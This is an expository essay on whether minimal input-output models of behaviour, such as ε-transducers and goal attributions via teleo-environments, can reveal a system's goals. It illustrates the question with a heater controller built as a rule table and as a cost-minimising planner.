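# Whether Minimal Input-Output Models of Behaviour Reveal an Agent's Goals

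## The question and the concepts it needs

An input-output model describes how a system, such as an animal or a machine, responds to what it receives, without describing its internal workings. In complexity science, the ε-transducer is the smallest suitable model that predicts a system's outputs as well as the system's entire past would. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a model can show that a system pursues a goal, or identify that goal.

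The question is older than the mathematics used to address it. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, an early paper of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) separated the study of an object's outputs and their relation to its inputs from the study of its inner organisation. They wanted to discuss purpose using only the first kind of study. They proposed that behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, even though it was designed for a purpose, because its movement has no final condition to reach. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, perhaps so vague that the distinction might look useless, but they kept it. Much of the later work tries to establish how much behaviour that phrase covers.

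### One heater controller, built twice

A controller switches a room heater on and off. At each time step, a sensor sends it one of three inputs (cold, middling or hot). The controller outputs on when the input is cold, outputs off when it is hot, and repeats its last output when it is middling. It starts with the heat off.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) described nearly the same device, a thermostat that leaves the heat as it is within a band two degrees wide. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK.

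Now suppose two engineers each build the controller. The first stores a table of six rules, one for each pairing of last output and input, and the circuit looks up the rule that applies. The second builds a planner that stores a discomfort penalty of 3 for heating a hot room or leaving a cold one unheated, and a penalty of 1 for any change of output. At each step, the planner adds up the penalties for on and for off, and emits the output with the lower total.

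| Last output | Input | Planner's cost of on | Planner's cost of off | Output of both builds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | cold | 1 | 3 | on |
| off | middling | 1 | 0 | off |
| off | hot | 4 | 0 | off |
| on | cold | 0 | 4 | on |
| on | middling | 0 | 1 | on |
| on | hot | 3 | 1 | off |

The first build contains only the two left-hand columns and the right-hand one. The planner computes the costs in between. Both always give the same outputs for the same inputs, so the outputs are no evidence of which engineer made the box.

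An observer could time the two boxes, or measure the current they draw, and might find that the planner is slower. This would add a new output to the description, and the first engineer could then add a delay to the table so that the boxes matched again. Still, the choice of what to count as output matters. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, concede that their purely behavioural framework leaves out the form in which a system holds its goals and beliefs, and they suspect that an account of delays and errors would need to include that form.

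Behaviour also leaves open what the controller is for. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, pointed out that a thermostat's control mechanism, attached to different parts, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If the inputs come from a float and the output goes to a pump, "cold" becomes "low" and "on" becomes "fill", but the six rules stay the same. Even an observer who knows about the room and has guessed the planner's design cannot recover its numbers, because any switching cost above 0 and below 3 yields the same outputs. An owner who dreads wear on the boiler could therefore have ordered the same controller as one who barely minds it.

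### The physical and the intentional stance

Dennett supplied the vocabulary that most of this literature uses. To take the physical stance towards a system is to work out its behaviour from its physical constitution, the forces acting on it and the laws of physics. To take the intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent, decide which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. One can trace the current through the heater controller, or one can say that it wants the room comfortable and thinks the room is cold. (Dennett also holds that being reliably predictable in the second way is all there is to having beliefs, a further claim that many reject.)

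The physical stance and the intentional stance each work on both boxes, the table and the planner. McGregor and colleagues stress that mechanistic and goal-based descriptions are two explanations of one system's behaviour, not two kinds of system.

### Three questions about goals

Someone who asks "Does it have a goal?" may want to know whether the system has any goal at all, which goal it has, or whether something inside it represents the goal. People often treat these as one question, but they can have different answers.

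People have disagreed for decades about whether thermostats have goals. McGregor and colleagues cite textbook authors who count thermostats as agents and philosophers who reply that they only behave, in some ways, as if they were. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make the answer relative to the observer. They describe a device directly, as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. A falling stone is easy to classify as a device, because Newtonian physics explains why its path is a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case because the device description, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", and the agent description, "keep the temperature close to the setting", are about equally simple.

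The heater controller remains a borderline case even when feedback is considered. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, meaning signals from the goal that correct the behaviour. Both builds of the controller get such signals when they heat the room they are in, but not on a workbench where an experimenter feeds in temperatures from a list. The controllers are the same in both settings, so feedback in this sense belongs to the controller and its surroundings together.

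Asking which goal a system has assumes that it has one. Economists make this assumption when they infer preferences from choices, and engineers make it when they infer a robot's objective from a demonstration. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the inference is hard because there can be several different reasons for doing the same thing. Finding a goal that fits the behaviour also does not establish that the system has a goal, since a procedure that searches a list of goals for the best match will return one even for a stone.

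The two heater builds differ in whether something inside them represents the goal. The planner stores costs and uses them, while the table stores none, although its designer may have had the same costs in mind. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a more impressive example than the table. It can play at a high level without searching through future moves, and Orseau and colleagues call it entirely reactive. Yet its mechanical description is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So the case for describing a system by a goal can be strong even when nobody has found a goal stored in it.

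Conversely, if the planner's output wire is cut, its stored costs remain but the behaviour stops. McCarthy considered a similar case, a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He wanted to keep saying that it knows whether the room is too cold, because that helps the person who has to repair it.

Recent work on AI systems keeps this question apart from the other two. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that misses its target in a grid world but acts sensibly on a mistaken picture of the grid. An observer who scored only arrivals would misjudge this agent, so the researchers also decoded the model's picture of the grid from its internal activations and checked its moves against that picture. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) distinguish the form of a goal from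 its content, which makes it possible to ask whether two goal representations capture the same behaviour, as switching costs of 1 and 2 in the planner do. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), however, examines the assumptions behind both behavioural tests and probes of internal states, and concludes that goal-directedness is only a sign of how well a formal model fits the system, not an objective measure.

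### A record of behaviour and the whole of it

A finite record may leave much undetermined for ordinary reasons. Suppose someone logs the heater controller through a hard winter in which the sensor never reads hot. The controller stays off until the first cold reading and then stays on. That log fits our controller and a switch that jams in the on position the first time it closes equally well.

More tests would expose the jammed switch, but no finite number of tests exposes every rival. Edward Moore proved this in 1956 for machines with finitely many states. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) quotes his result that, for any machine and any experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given the same outcome but that some further experiment could distinguish from it. Fields explains that finite observation can set a lower bound on the number of states a system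 has, but never an upper bound. For example, a controller might copy ours except that it switches off after ten thousand middling readings in a row, and any shorter test would miss the difference. An observer who knew in advance that the output depends only on the last output and the present input could finish in six trials, but could not have learned this from the record.

McGregor and colleagues assume a theorist with complete knowledge of behaviour, who knows how the system would respond to any number of different input sequences, over any number of trials, including sequences it will never meet. No experimenter has this knowledge, but assuming it makes negative results stronger, because if the goal is still open when the observer knows everything about the behaviour, collecting more data cannot help. The two heater builds are an example, since their complete behaviour is identical. Skalse,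 Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the corresponding point about goals expressed as numerical rewards, several of which often fit equally well even in the limit of infinite data.

The ε-transducer summarises complete behaviour, so Moore's theorem bears on whether anyone could be sure of having the right one. What the right one would reveal about goals is a separate problem.

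### The formal vocabulary

At each time step t, a system receives an input x_t and emits an output y_t. People who regard the system as an agent usually call the input an observation and the output an action. A history is everything received and emitted so far, including the present input. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each output after each history. For the heater controller, every probability is 0 or 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next input after each history. The heater controller's environment consists of the room, the weather and whoever opens the windows.

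A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment with a state, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The finite version in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a number of steps, an initial state, a table of transition probabilities and a reward. A crude MDP for the heater has six states, one for each combination of temperature band and last output. The state includes the last output because the switching cost depends on it. One entry in the transition table might give a 0.3 probability that a cold room becomes middling with the heat on. If the next reading also depends on things the sensor doesn't report, such as wall temperature, the state is partly hidden and the model is a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

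A reward function assigns a number to states, actions or transitions, and the agent is supposed to maximise the expected sum of those numbers, usually with later ones discounted. Negating the planner's costs gives a reward function, but the planner counts only the present step, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a policy or from observed behaviour. It needs an assumption about how reward gives rise to behaviour, which Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model. In the simplest model, the agent always chooses a best action. Orseau and colleagues use a model that allows for errors, in which the agent chooses a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action the rest of the time. (This ε is an error rate, unrelated to the ε-transducer.) Simple models like these never match human behaviour exactly, and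 much of Skalse and Abate's analysis concerns how much error this causes in the inferred reward.

In information theory, the entropy of a probability distribution, in bits, is −Σ p log₂ p. It measures how uncertain one is about an outcome before observing it. If the heat is on half the time and nothing else is known, the entropy of a single output is 1 bit. If the heat is on nine-tenths of the time, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits.

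The negative log likelihood of a hypothesis is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened, so lower is better. Suppose we record ten outputs of the heater controller, together with the inputs. The hypothesis that the controller tosses a fair coin gives those outputs a probability of 1 in 1,024, so its negative log likelihood is 10 bits, or about 6.9 in the natural logarithms that Orseau and colleagues use. The six-rule table and the planner both give the outputs probability 1, so each scores 0.

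## How the minimal input-output model is built and what it leaves out

A complete list of the heater controller's behaviour would be endless, but most of it would be redundant, because an old reading makes no difference once a later one has switched the heat on or off. Computational mechanics, a branch of complexity science, removes this redundancy by keeping only the information from the past that helps predict the future. It first dealt with processes that have no input, such as a string of coin tosses. In *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) extended it to systems with inputs, which they call channels. The resulting model is the ε-transducer.

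The construction of a minimal input-output model assumes that the system's output never depends on future inputs, that its way of responding stays the same over time, and that it has some response to every input sequence. The heater controller meets all three conditions.

### Sorting pasts by what can follow them

Call a record of all inputs and outputs before the present step a past. (It is a history, as defined earlier, without the present input.) Barnett and Crutchfield count two pasts, h and h′, as equivalent when they give the same distribution of future outputs for every future sequence of inputs:

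P(y_t, y_{t+1}, … | x_t, x_{t+1}, …, h) = P(y_t, y_{t+1}, … | x_t, x_{t+1}, …, h′) for all x_t, x_{t+1}, …

Each causal state is a class of equivalent pasts. Despite the name, finding one does not locate any part inside the machine.

Suppose one heater controller has received the readings cold and then middling, and another has received hot and then cold. Both now have the heat on and will respond identically to any later readings, so their pasts belong to the same causal state. A third controller has received cold and then hot, and its heat is off. If the next reading is middling, the first two output on and the third outputs off, so the third past belongs to a different causal state. Comparing all pasts this way gives exactly two causal states, one for pasts that end with the heat on and one for those that end with it off. The empty past belongs to the off state because the controller starts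 with the heat off.

Pasts share a causal state only if they agree for *every* future input sequence. If the next reading is cold, all three controllers output "on" and behave identically afterwards. An experimenter who began every test with a cold reading would therefore see no difference between them and would count one causal state instead of two.

Labelled probabilities then join the causal states. For each state i, input x and output y, the ε-transducer gives the probability that a system in state i that receives x will emit y and move to state j. For the heater controller, these are the six rules in the first engineer's table, with the last output now serving as the name of the state. (McGregor and colleagues describe the same complete behaviour with a transducer defined by what it may emit next and which transducer it then becomes.)

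### Unifilarity and the minimality theorem

Barnett and Crutchfield prove that the present causal state, the input and the output together determine the next causal state, a property called unifilarity. If two pasts give the same probabilities for every possible future, they give the same probabilities for futures that begin with a particular input a and output b. Dividing by the probability of b given a leaves the distribution over the rest of the future, which must also be the same for both pasts. So adding the same input and output to two equivalent pasts gives two equivalent pasts, unless that input-output pair can never occur. An observer who once knows the causal state can therefore track it indefinitely by watching the inputs and outputs.

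Some models lack this property. Barnett and Crutchfield describe a channel with two hidden states, A and B, each with two equally likely transitions. In A, the channel copies its input to its output, then either stays in A or moves to B. In B, it either copies its input and stays, or flips its input (from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0) and moves to A. After a flip, an observer knows the channel is in A, but after any copy that follows, it could be in either state. The best forecast is different for each number of copies since the last flip, so the ε-transducer has infinitely many states, even though two are enough to run the channel. The ε-transducer is the smallest model for *predicting* a system from its record, and it can be far larger than the smallest machine that behaves like the system.

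The statistical complexity of an ε-transducer is the entropy of the distribution over its causal states, where each state's probability is the share of time the system spends in it under a given stream of inputs. Suppose the heater controller receives cold, middling and hot readings at random, each with probability 1/3. It leaves the off state on a cold reading and the on state on a hot reading. These readings are equally likely, so it spends half its time in each state, and its statistical complexity is 1 bit. Under constant cold it is always on, and its complexity is 0 bits. If half the readings are cold and a tenth are hot, again at random, it is on five-sixths of the time and its complexity is about 0.65 bits. Barnett and Crutchfield remove this dependence on the inputs by taking the highest value that any stream of inputs can produce, which is 1 bit for the heater controller.

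They then prove that the causal states predict future outputs as well as the entire past does, so no other way of sorting pasts can predict better. A rival sorting that predicts equally well may split a causal state into smaller classes, but it cannot combine pasts from two causal states, because it would then average two different forecasts and lose accuracy. The rival's state therefore determines the causal state, so the rival's entropy cannot be lower than that of the causal states, whatever the inputs. If the two entropies are equal for every input stream, the sortings are identical except for the names of their states. These results ignore sets of pasts that have probability zero. The ε-transducer is therefore the unique model with the least statistical complexity among maximally predictive unifilar models.

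For the heater controller, one such rival model groups pasts by both the last reading and the last output. A cold reading always leaves the heat on and a hot one always leaves it off, so only four classes occur. This model also predicts perfectly, but under uniformly random readings its entropy is about 1.92 bits, compared with 1 bit for the causal states.

### From environments to policies

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, also arrive at the ε-transducer, starting from a different problem. They want to build efficient simulated worlds for testing AI agents, and they ask how far one can simplify a world model without changing what any agent could observe. They call a world model predictive if its state contains no information about future outputs beyond what past inputs and outputs already provide. They simplify models by bisimulation, which merges states that behave equivalently.

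Their main result here is that merging the states of any predictive model as far as possible yields the ε-transducer, apart from the names of the states. In the four-class model of the heater controller, for example, the two classes with the heat on respond alike and merge, and so do the two with the heat off. Two modellers who start with very different predictive models of the same system will therefore reach the same model after merging.

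That condition excludes many models. The two-state model of the flipping channel is not predictive, because knowing whether the channel is in A or B would allow a better forecast than the record alone, and merging states cannot turn two states into infinitely many. Rosas and colleagues explain that merging states in this wider class of models usually does not produce the smallest possible model. They can guarantee a smallest model for this class only by allowing negative "probabilities", which make it impossible to sample a sequence of states from the model.

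In *AI in a vat*, the inputs are an agent's actions and the outputs are what the environment returns, so the minimal model describes the environment. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same construction to the agent's policy, with observations as inputs and actions as outputs. The resulting model treats two pasts as equivalent when the agent would act the same way after either one, whatever it observes from then on.

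The models of the two sides of an interaction can differ greatly in size. In an example from Baltieri and colleagues, the environment holds a hidden bit and returns a noisy reading of it. One action replaces the bit with a fresh coin toss and the other leaves it alone. If an agent keeps leaving it alone, evidence about the bit gradually accumulates, and each level of evidence supports a different forecast. The environment therefore has infinitely many causal states, even though it has no apparent goal. The controller that interacts with it has three memory states and, modelled as an agent, only finitely many causal states.

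The word "agent" also implies little about goals in this literature. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) uses transducers to describe agents that respond to each other, and proves that two transducers in a feedback loop can produce any joint process of two streams of symbols. One could therefore model a record of rainfall and river levels as two "agents", but this would not be evidence that either has goals.

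The number of causal states also depends on a convention about timing. Barnett and Crutchfield let the output at a given step depend on the input at that same step, as the heater controller's output does. Baltieri and colleagues instead treat the current observation as the input to the agent's next action. Either convention is valid, but state counts are comparable only between models that use the same one. For example, if the inputs are 0s and 1s, a channel that outputs its previous input has two causal states, because it has to store one symbol. If one renumbers the outputs so that each shares a time step with the input it repeats, the channel copies its current input and has one causal state.

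### What the number of states measures

The table compares the heater controller with four other systems, using Barnett and Crutchfield's timing convention.

| System | Causal states | Statistical complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin-tosser that ignores its input | 1 | 0 bits |
| Optimal memoryless policy in a fully observed MDP | 1 | 0 bits |
| Heater controller | 2 | 1 bit under uniformly random readings |
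| Channel that reports the running parity of its inputs | 2 | 1 bit under fair-coin inputs |
| Channel with hidden states A and B | infinitely many | about 2.71 bits under any inputs |

The parity channel outputs 1 if it has received an odd number of 1s so far, and 0 otherwise. Its rule is y_t = x_t ⊕ y_{t−1}, where ⊕ (exclusive or) gives 1 when its two arguments differ. Only the last output matters for predicting how the channel will respond to future inputs, so there are two causal states. Under fair-coin inputs, the channel changes state half the time and spends equal time in each, so the state holds 1 bit of information. A lamp with a single push-button is a parity channel, because each press switches it between off and on.

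The push-button lamp and the heater controller thus have the same number of causal states and can have the same statistical complexity, but their transitions differ. After a cold reading, the heat is on regardless of the controller's previous state, whereas a press always switches the lamp to its other state. A lamp with separate on and off buttons has the same transitions as the heater controller. Their ε-transducers are identical once "cold" is relabelled "on button", "hot" "off button" and "middling" "no press". Reaching one result from different starting points looks purposeful, yet most people would say that only the person pressing this lamp's buttons has a goal.

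The optimal policy in the table is a more striking case. In a finite, fully observed MDP with discounted rewards, at least one optimal policy chooses its action from the present state alone. Treat the MDP's state as the input x and the action as the output y, and let π(y | x) be the probability of each action in each state. For any past h and any number of further steps n,

P(y_t, …, y_{t+n} | x_t, …, x_{t+n}, h) = π(y_t | x_t) × … × π(y_{t+n} | x_{t+n}).

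The past h does not appear on the right-hand side, so all pasts are equivalent. The policy therefore has one causal state, which it occupies with probability 1, and its statistical complexity is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. The same is true of the worst memoryless policy and of one that chooses every action at random. AlphaGo's policy network, which Orseau and colleagues called entirely reactive, also has a single causal state if everything it receives at each move counts as its input.

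These numbers measure how much of the past a system must store to produce its behaviour, which depends partly on what its inputs already contain. If an engineer wires the heater controller's last output back into its input, the controller receives the full state of the heater's MDP. It no longer has to store that output, so its two causal states become one. It still heats the room as before, and its owner wants the same thing from it.

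A count of causal states can still rule out some goals, or at least success at them. Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex*, give the example of an agent that watches a series of coin flips and has to announce whether each outcome matches the one two flips earlier. To do this perfectly, it has to remember the last two outcomes, which takes two bits, or four causal states. A system with only two causal states will make mistakes if it attempts this task, but a system with four may be pursuing a different goal or none at all.

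### Classical and quantum memory

Statistical complexity assumes that memory is classical, with states that are always fully distinguishable. A quantum memory can hold states that overlap, so that no measurement separates them with certainty, and a mixture of overlapping states has lower entropy than the same mixture of distinct ones. Elliott, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum adaptive agents with efficient long-term memories*, prove that a quantum agent using the least possible memory can still have one memory state per causal state. In the agents they design, two memory states overlap unless some sequence of inputs guarantees responses that distinguish them. The reduction in memory can grow without bound for some strategies, such as those that track a continuous quantity to ever finer precision. The heater controller gets no reduction, because its two states always respond differently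 to a middling reading.

Which of two strategies needs less memory can therefore depend on whether the memory is classical or quantum. Kechrimparis and colleagues compare two particle detectors, each of which receives a particle with probability 4/5 at every step. One is noiseless but reports each particle a step late. The other misses particles with some probability, and after each detection it registers nothing for one step. If the noisy detector's chance of missing a particle is 1/2, it needs about 0.86 bits of classical memory, and the delayed detector needs about 0.72. With quantum memory, the noisy detector needs about 0.52 bits while the delayed one still needs 0.72, so the order reverses. This happens for any chance of missing between about 0.3 and 0.68, and they expect such reversals to be very common.

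Sundar and Elliott (2026) point out in *Dimension Reduction for Quantum Adaptive Agents* that lower entropy does not necessarily mean a smaller physical memory. By accepting small errors, they turn the saving in entropy into a saving in memory size. For a resettable clock with 256 states, they reduced the quantum memory to four dimensions. The smallest classical clock they found with the same accuracy had eleven states.

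### One model for both heater builds

Barnett and Crutchfield remark that the corresponding minimal model for processes without inputs is unique, and that researchers have therefore treated its structure as the structure of the underlying system. Doing the same for the heater controller would be right about memory, because the table and the planner both have to store the last output, the table to find the applicable rule and the planner to work out the cost of switching. But it would be wrong about mechanism, because the ε-transducer is defined only in terms of inputs and outputs. These are always the same for the two builds, so both have the same ε-transducer even though only the planner computes costs.

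The planner's goal also doesn't increase the number of causal states. Its stored penalties are the same after every past, so they can't be used to distinguish one past from another, though these constants would lengthen a full description of the planner.

A stored goal can affect the causal states if it changes over time. Suppose the planner has a dial that sets the switching penalty, that turning the dial counts as an input, and that the planner repeats its last output while someone turns it. If the dial switches between penalties of 1 and 2, the planner follows the same six rules at either setting, so there are still two causal states. If it switches between 1 and 4, the rules differ. At 4, the penalty for changing the output is always greater than the discomfort the change would relieve, so the planner leaves the heat as it is whatever the reading. An observer then needs to know both the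 dial setting and the last output to predict what comes next, so there are four causal states. However, the ε-transducer doesn't identify the dial setting as a preference or the last output as a mere record, and a longer table of rules with no penalty or discomfort values would have the same four states.

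## Why almost any behaviour can be read as pursuing some goal

The ε-transducer describes everything the heater controller would do but doesn't identify any of it as a goal. An observer can also start with a task and check whether the controller's complete behaviour would be the best possible way to carry it out. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) define this check mathematically and prove that almost any behaviour passes it for some task. In the companion paper, McGregor and colleagues explain the framework informally and connect it to Dennett's intentional stance.

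### Behaviour without states

McGregor and colleagues define a transducer as a pair π = (P, T). P gives the probability of each possible next output. T takes the output that occurred and the input that followed, and returns another transducer that describes the system from then on. This definition refers to itself and has no base case, but a mathematical method called coinduction makes such definitions rigorous. Applying T repeatedly gives the probability of any sequence of outputs for any sequence of inputs, so the pair fully describes the system's behaviour.

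In each step, the output comes before the input. With this timing, the heater controller alternates between two transducers. The first emits "off" and becomes the second after a cold reading, and the second emits "on" and becomes the first again after a hot reading.

These two transducers correspond to the controller's two causal states. McGregor and colleagues treat them as mathematical objects, not as the states of a machine, and do not look for the smallest machine that has them. They also drop the assumption that a system responds the same way at all times. Their histories begin at a first step, so a controller whose contacts slowly corrode until it stops responding still counts as a transducer.

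### Goals as imagined environments

A teleo-environment is a transducer that takes the system's outputs as its inputs and emits the readings that the system receives. At each step it also emits a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the system does not receive. McGregor and colleagues write S(π, ε) for the probability that a policy π brings about success at least once in a teleo-environment ε. The policy is optimal for ε if no other policy has a higher probability of doing so.

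If π is optimal for ε, they call ε a permissible attribution. An observer can then describe the system, without contradiction, as an ideally rational agent that believes its surroundings behave like ε and wants success to occur. This description does not depend on the system's real surroundings. The observer may vary the beliefs and the goal together, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a known environment and infers only the reward.

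This freedom allows very different interpretations of the heater controller. In one hypothetical room, heating after a cold reading, or not heating after a hot one, returns the temperature to middling, while the opposite output leaves it unchanged. Each middling reading comes with a one-in-ten chance of success. In a second room, the heater cools, so heating keeps a cold room cold and not heating keeps a hot room hot. There, each cold or hot reading comes with the one-in-ten chance of success. In both rooms, the output makes no difference after a middling reading, and there is a small risk at every step that everything stops for good, so delay lowers the chance of success. The controller is optimal for both rooms, so it can be interpreted as wanting a comfortable temperature and understanding heaters, or as wanting an uncomfortable one and wrongly believing that heaters cool.

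Some attributions of goals and beliefs fit every system. In what McGregor and colleagues call the doom environment, success never occurs. Every policy has a success probability of 0, so all policies are optimal because none does better than another. An observer can therefore say that a falling stone, a coin-tosser or a person wants something it believes to be impossible. Since every system has at least this attribution, having one cannot distinguish agents from anything else.

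### The determinism theorem

A stricter test requires a teleo-environment in which the system's policy is the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues say that such an environment specifies the policy. Their main theorem is that some teleo-environment specifies a policy if and only if the policy is deterministic, meaning it gives one output with probability 1 after every history.

To prove that every deterministic policy π passes, McGregor and colleagues build a testing environment for it. At each step, the environment emits one of the possible readings, each with equal probability. As long as the system has output exactly what π would have output, each step also has a fixed chance of success. After the first deviation, success never occurs. They set the chance at 3/4, but any value strictly between 0 and 1 would work. We will use 1/2 because it makes the arithmetic simpler.

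1. A system that always follows π gets a new chance after every step. The probability that it has missed all of its first n chances is 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0, so it succeeds eventually with probability 1.
2. Any other policy deviates from π after some history that can occur. If it deviates after n obeyed steps, it has had n chances and will get no more. Its chance of success on that history falls from 1 to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.
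3. Every reading is possible at every step, so that history has a probability above 0. The other policy's overall chance of success is therefore below 1, and π is the only optimal policy.

The loss can be small. Suppose another heater controller follows the six rules except that it switches off when the first three readings are cold, middling and middling. A run begins with those readings with probability 1/27, and by then the controller has missed all three chances with probability 1/8. Its overall chance of success is therefore 1 − 1/216, slightly less than 1.

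McGregor and colleagues also prove that any environment that specifies a policy must share two features with this one. While the system follows the policy, success must never become certain, because the system could then do anything afterwards without lowering its chance of success. Every reading must also remain possible, because otherwise any response to the missing reading would do equally well. For example, a teleo-environment modelled on a winter with no hot readings could not specify the heater controller.

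The other half of the theorem is that no environment specifies a random policy. Take a heater controller that tosses a fair coin after its first middling reading. It is an equal mixture of two policies, one that heats at that point and one that does not, and both otherwise behave as it does. Its success probability in any teleo-environment ε is the average of theirs:

S(π, ε) = ½ S(π_on, ε) + ½ S(π_off, ε).

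An average cannot exceed both of the numbers being averaged, so at least one of these policies does at least as well as the coin-tosser. The coin-tosser can therefore be one of the best policies, but never the only best one. The same argument covers biased coins and policies that make random choices forever, because it only requires splitting a policy at one random choice.

The heater controller is deterministic, so it passes the strict test, but only one of the environments described so far specifies it:

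| Imagined environment | What the observer attributes to the controller | Is it the only optimal policy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doom | It wants something it believes impossible | No, every policy is optimal |
| Room where heating warms | It wants middling temperatures | No, any output after a middling reading is as good |
| Room where heating cools | It wants extreme temperatures | No, for the same reason |
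| Testing environment | It believes that any departure from its six rules ends all hope | Yes |

An observer can tell from the ε-transducer whether a policy is deterministic by checking whether each causal state gives one output with certainty for each input. But this check only detects randomness in the policy's outputs. A jammed switch and a push-button lamp are both deterministic, and each is the unique best solution to some task. A chess player who tosses a coin between two equally good openings is not the unique best solution to any task, and neither is a heater controller whose relay sticks at random once in a million steps.

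McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". It implies that an observer cannot recognise agents just by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task, which was a natural candidate for a distinguishing feature. They regard this as a challenge for the Bayesian test that Orseau and colleagues proposed. The theorem does not show that all goal attributions are equally good. For example, the testing environment is a poor explanation of the heater controller, because one must already know the six rules to write that environment down.

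### Comparison with decision theory

Decision theorists have similar, older results. Representation theorems, such as those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker, show that if a ranking of options by preference meets certain conditions, it is equivalent to a ranking by expected value. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea violates the conditions. These theorems therefore rule out some preferences, whereas the determinism theorem doesn't rule out any deterministic policy.

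McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour because they do not assume that an observer can see preferences directly. An observer can infer preferences from choices only if they already know the chooser's beliefs, and vice versa. The two imagined rooms illustrate the problem, since swapping both the belief and the goal leaves the heater controller's outputs unchanged.

This weaker starting point gives a weaker kind of uniqueness. In the classical theorems, two representations of the same ranking differ only by fairly simple transformations. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, they differ only in the zero point and unit of the utility scale, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. But teleo-environments that specify the same policy can have little in common.

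### How attributed beliefs change

If an attribution makes sense at one step, an updated version of it should make sense at the next. McGregor and colleagues prove that this holds when the system is optimal among all policies. Suppose π is optimal for ε, and the system then outputs a and receives s. The policy it follows from then on is optimal for ε updated on the output a, the input s, and the *absence* of success. If some other continuation did better in the updated environment, a policy that copied π up to that point and then switched to the better continuation would have beaten π from the start.

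Updating on the absence of success is strange, because the system never sees the success signal and may already have succeeded. McGregor and colleagues explain it with an example. On the first step, a system succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters environment X; otherwise it enters environment Y. It cannot tell from its inputs which environment it is in. It must take action A to succeed a second time in X, or action B to succeed for the first time in Y.

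Suppose the right action always works. Taking A gains nothing in X and fails in Y, so the system succeeds at least once with probability 0.9. Taking B guarantees at least one success. The optimal policy therefore takes B, even though X is nine times as likely as Y.

Updating on the absence of success gives the right action because it leaves Y as the only possibility. McGregor and colleagues call this rule value-laden filtering, where "filtering" is the statistical term for tracking a changing hidden quantity one observation at a time. The attributed belief is odd, though, because it has the system certain that it is in Y when it is probably in X.

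An observer can explain the same behaviour equally well without the peculiar belief by attributing a different goal to the system. If every success after the first is removed from the original environment, each policy has the same chance as before of succeeding at least once, and ordinary Bayesian updating works. On this reading, the system is 90% sure that it is in X, where it has nothing left to gain, and it takes B because of the 10% chance that it is not.

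### Limited memory and the absent-minded driver

So far, a system has counted as optimal only if it does at least as well as every possible policy. Real systems have limited memory and computing power, so McGregor and colleagues also define optimality within a restricted class of policies, where a policy only has to do as well as the others in the class.

The argument for value-laden filtering relied on switching from one policy to another after a particular history, which McGregor and colleagues call splicing. They prove that value-laden filtering still works in any class of policies that is closed under splicing, meaning that splicing two members always gives another member. Deterministic policies are closed under splicing, but policies with a fixed number of memory states are not if they have more than one possible output. Switching after a particular history requires remembering that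 it has occurred.

The absent-minded driver is the simplest example of how the determinism theorem can fail for memoryless policies. In the version McGregor and colleagues use, a motorway has endless identical exits and a driver with no memory wants to leave at the second. If the driver takes each exit with probability q, the chance of success is (1 − q)q, which is highest at q = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The two deterministic policies, always exiting and never exiting, both fail. Among memoryless policies, this task therefore specifies a random one.

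Value-laden filtering fails too. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the updated task is to take the next one. A memoryless driver who exits 99% of the time would do better at this than the original driver, who tosses a fair coin, so the updated task is no longer a permissible attribution for the original driver.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the example, with different payoffs, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. Their driver gets 4 for taking the second exit, 0 for the first, and 1 for passing both. The best advance plan is to exit with probability 1/3, which yields 4/3 on average. On reaching an exit, however, the driver can infer from this plan that there is a 0.6 probability it is the first, and given that belief an exit probability of 2/3 looks better. Piccione and Rubinstein found this paradoxical because the driver's preferences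 have not changed and the driver has learned nothing new. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations when planning differ from those when acting, but that this involves no inconsistency.

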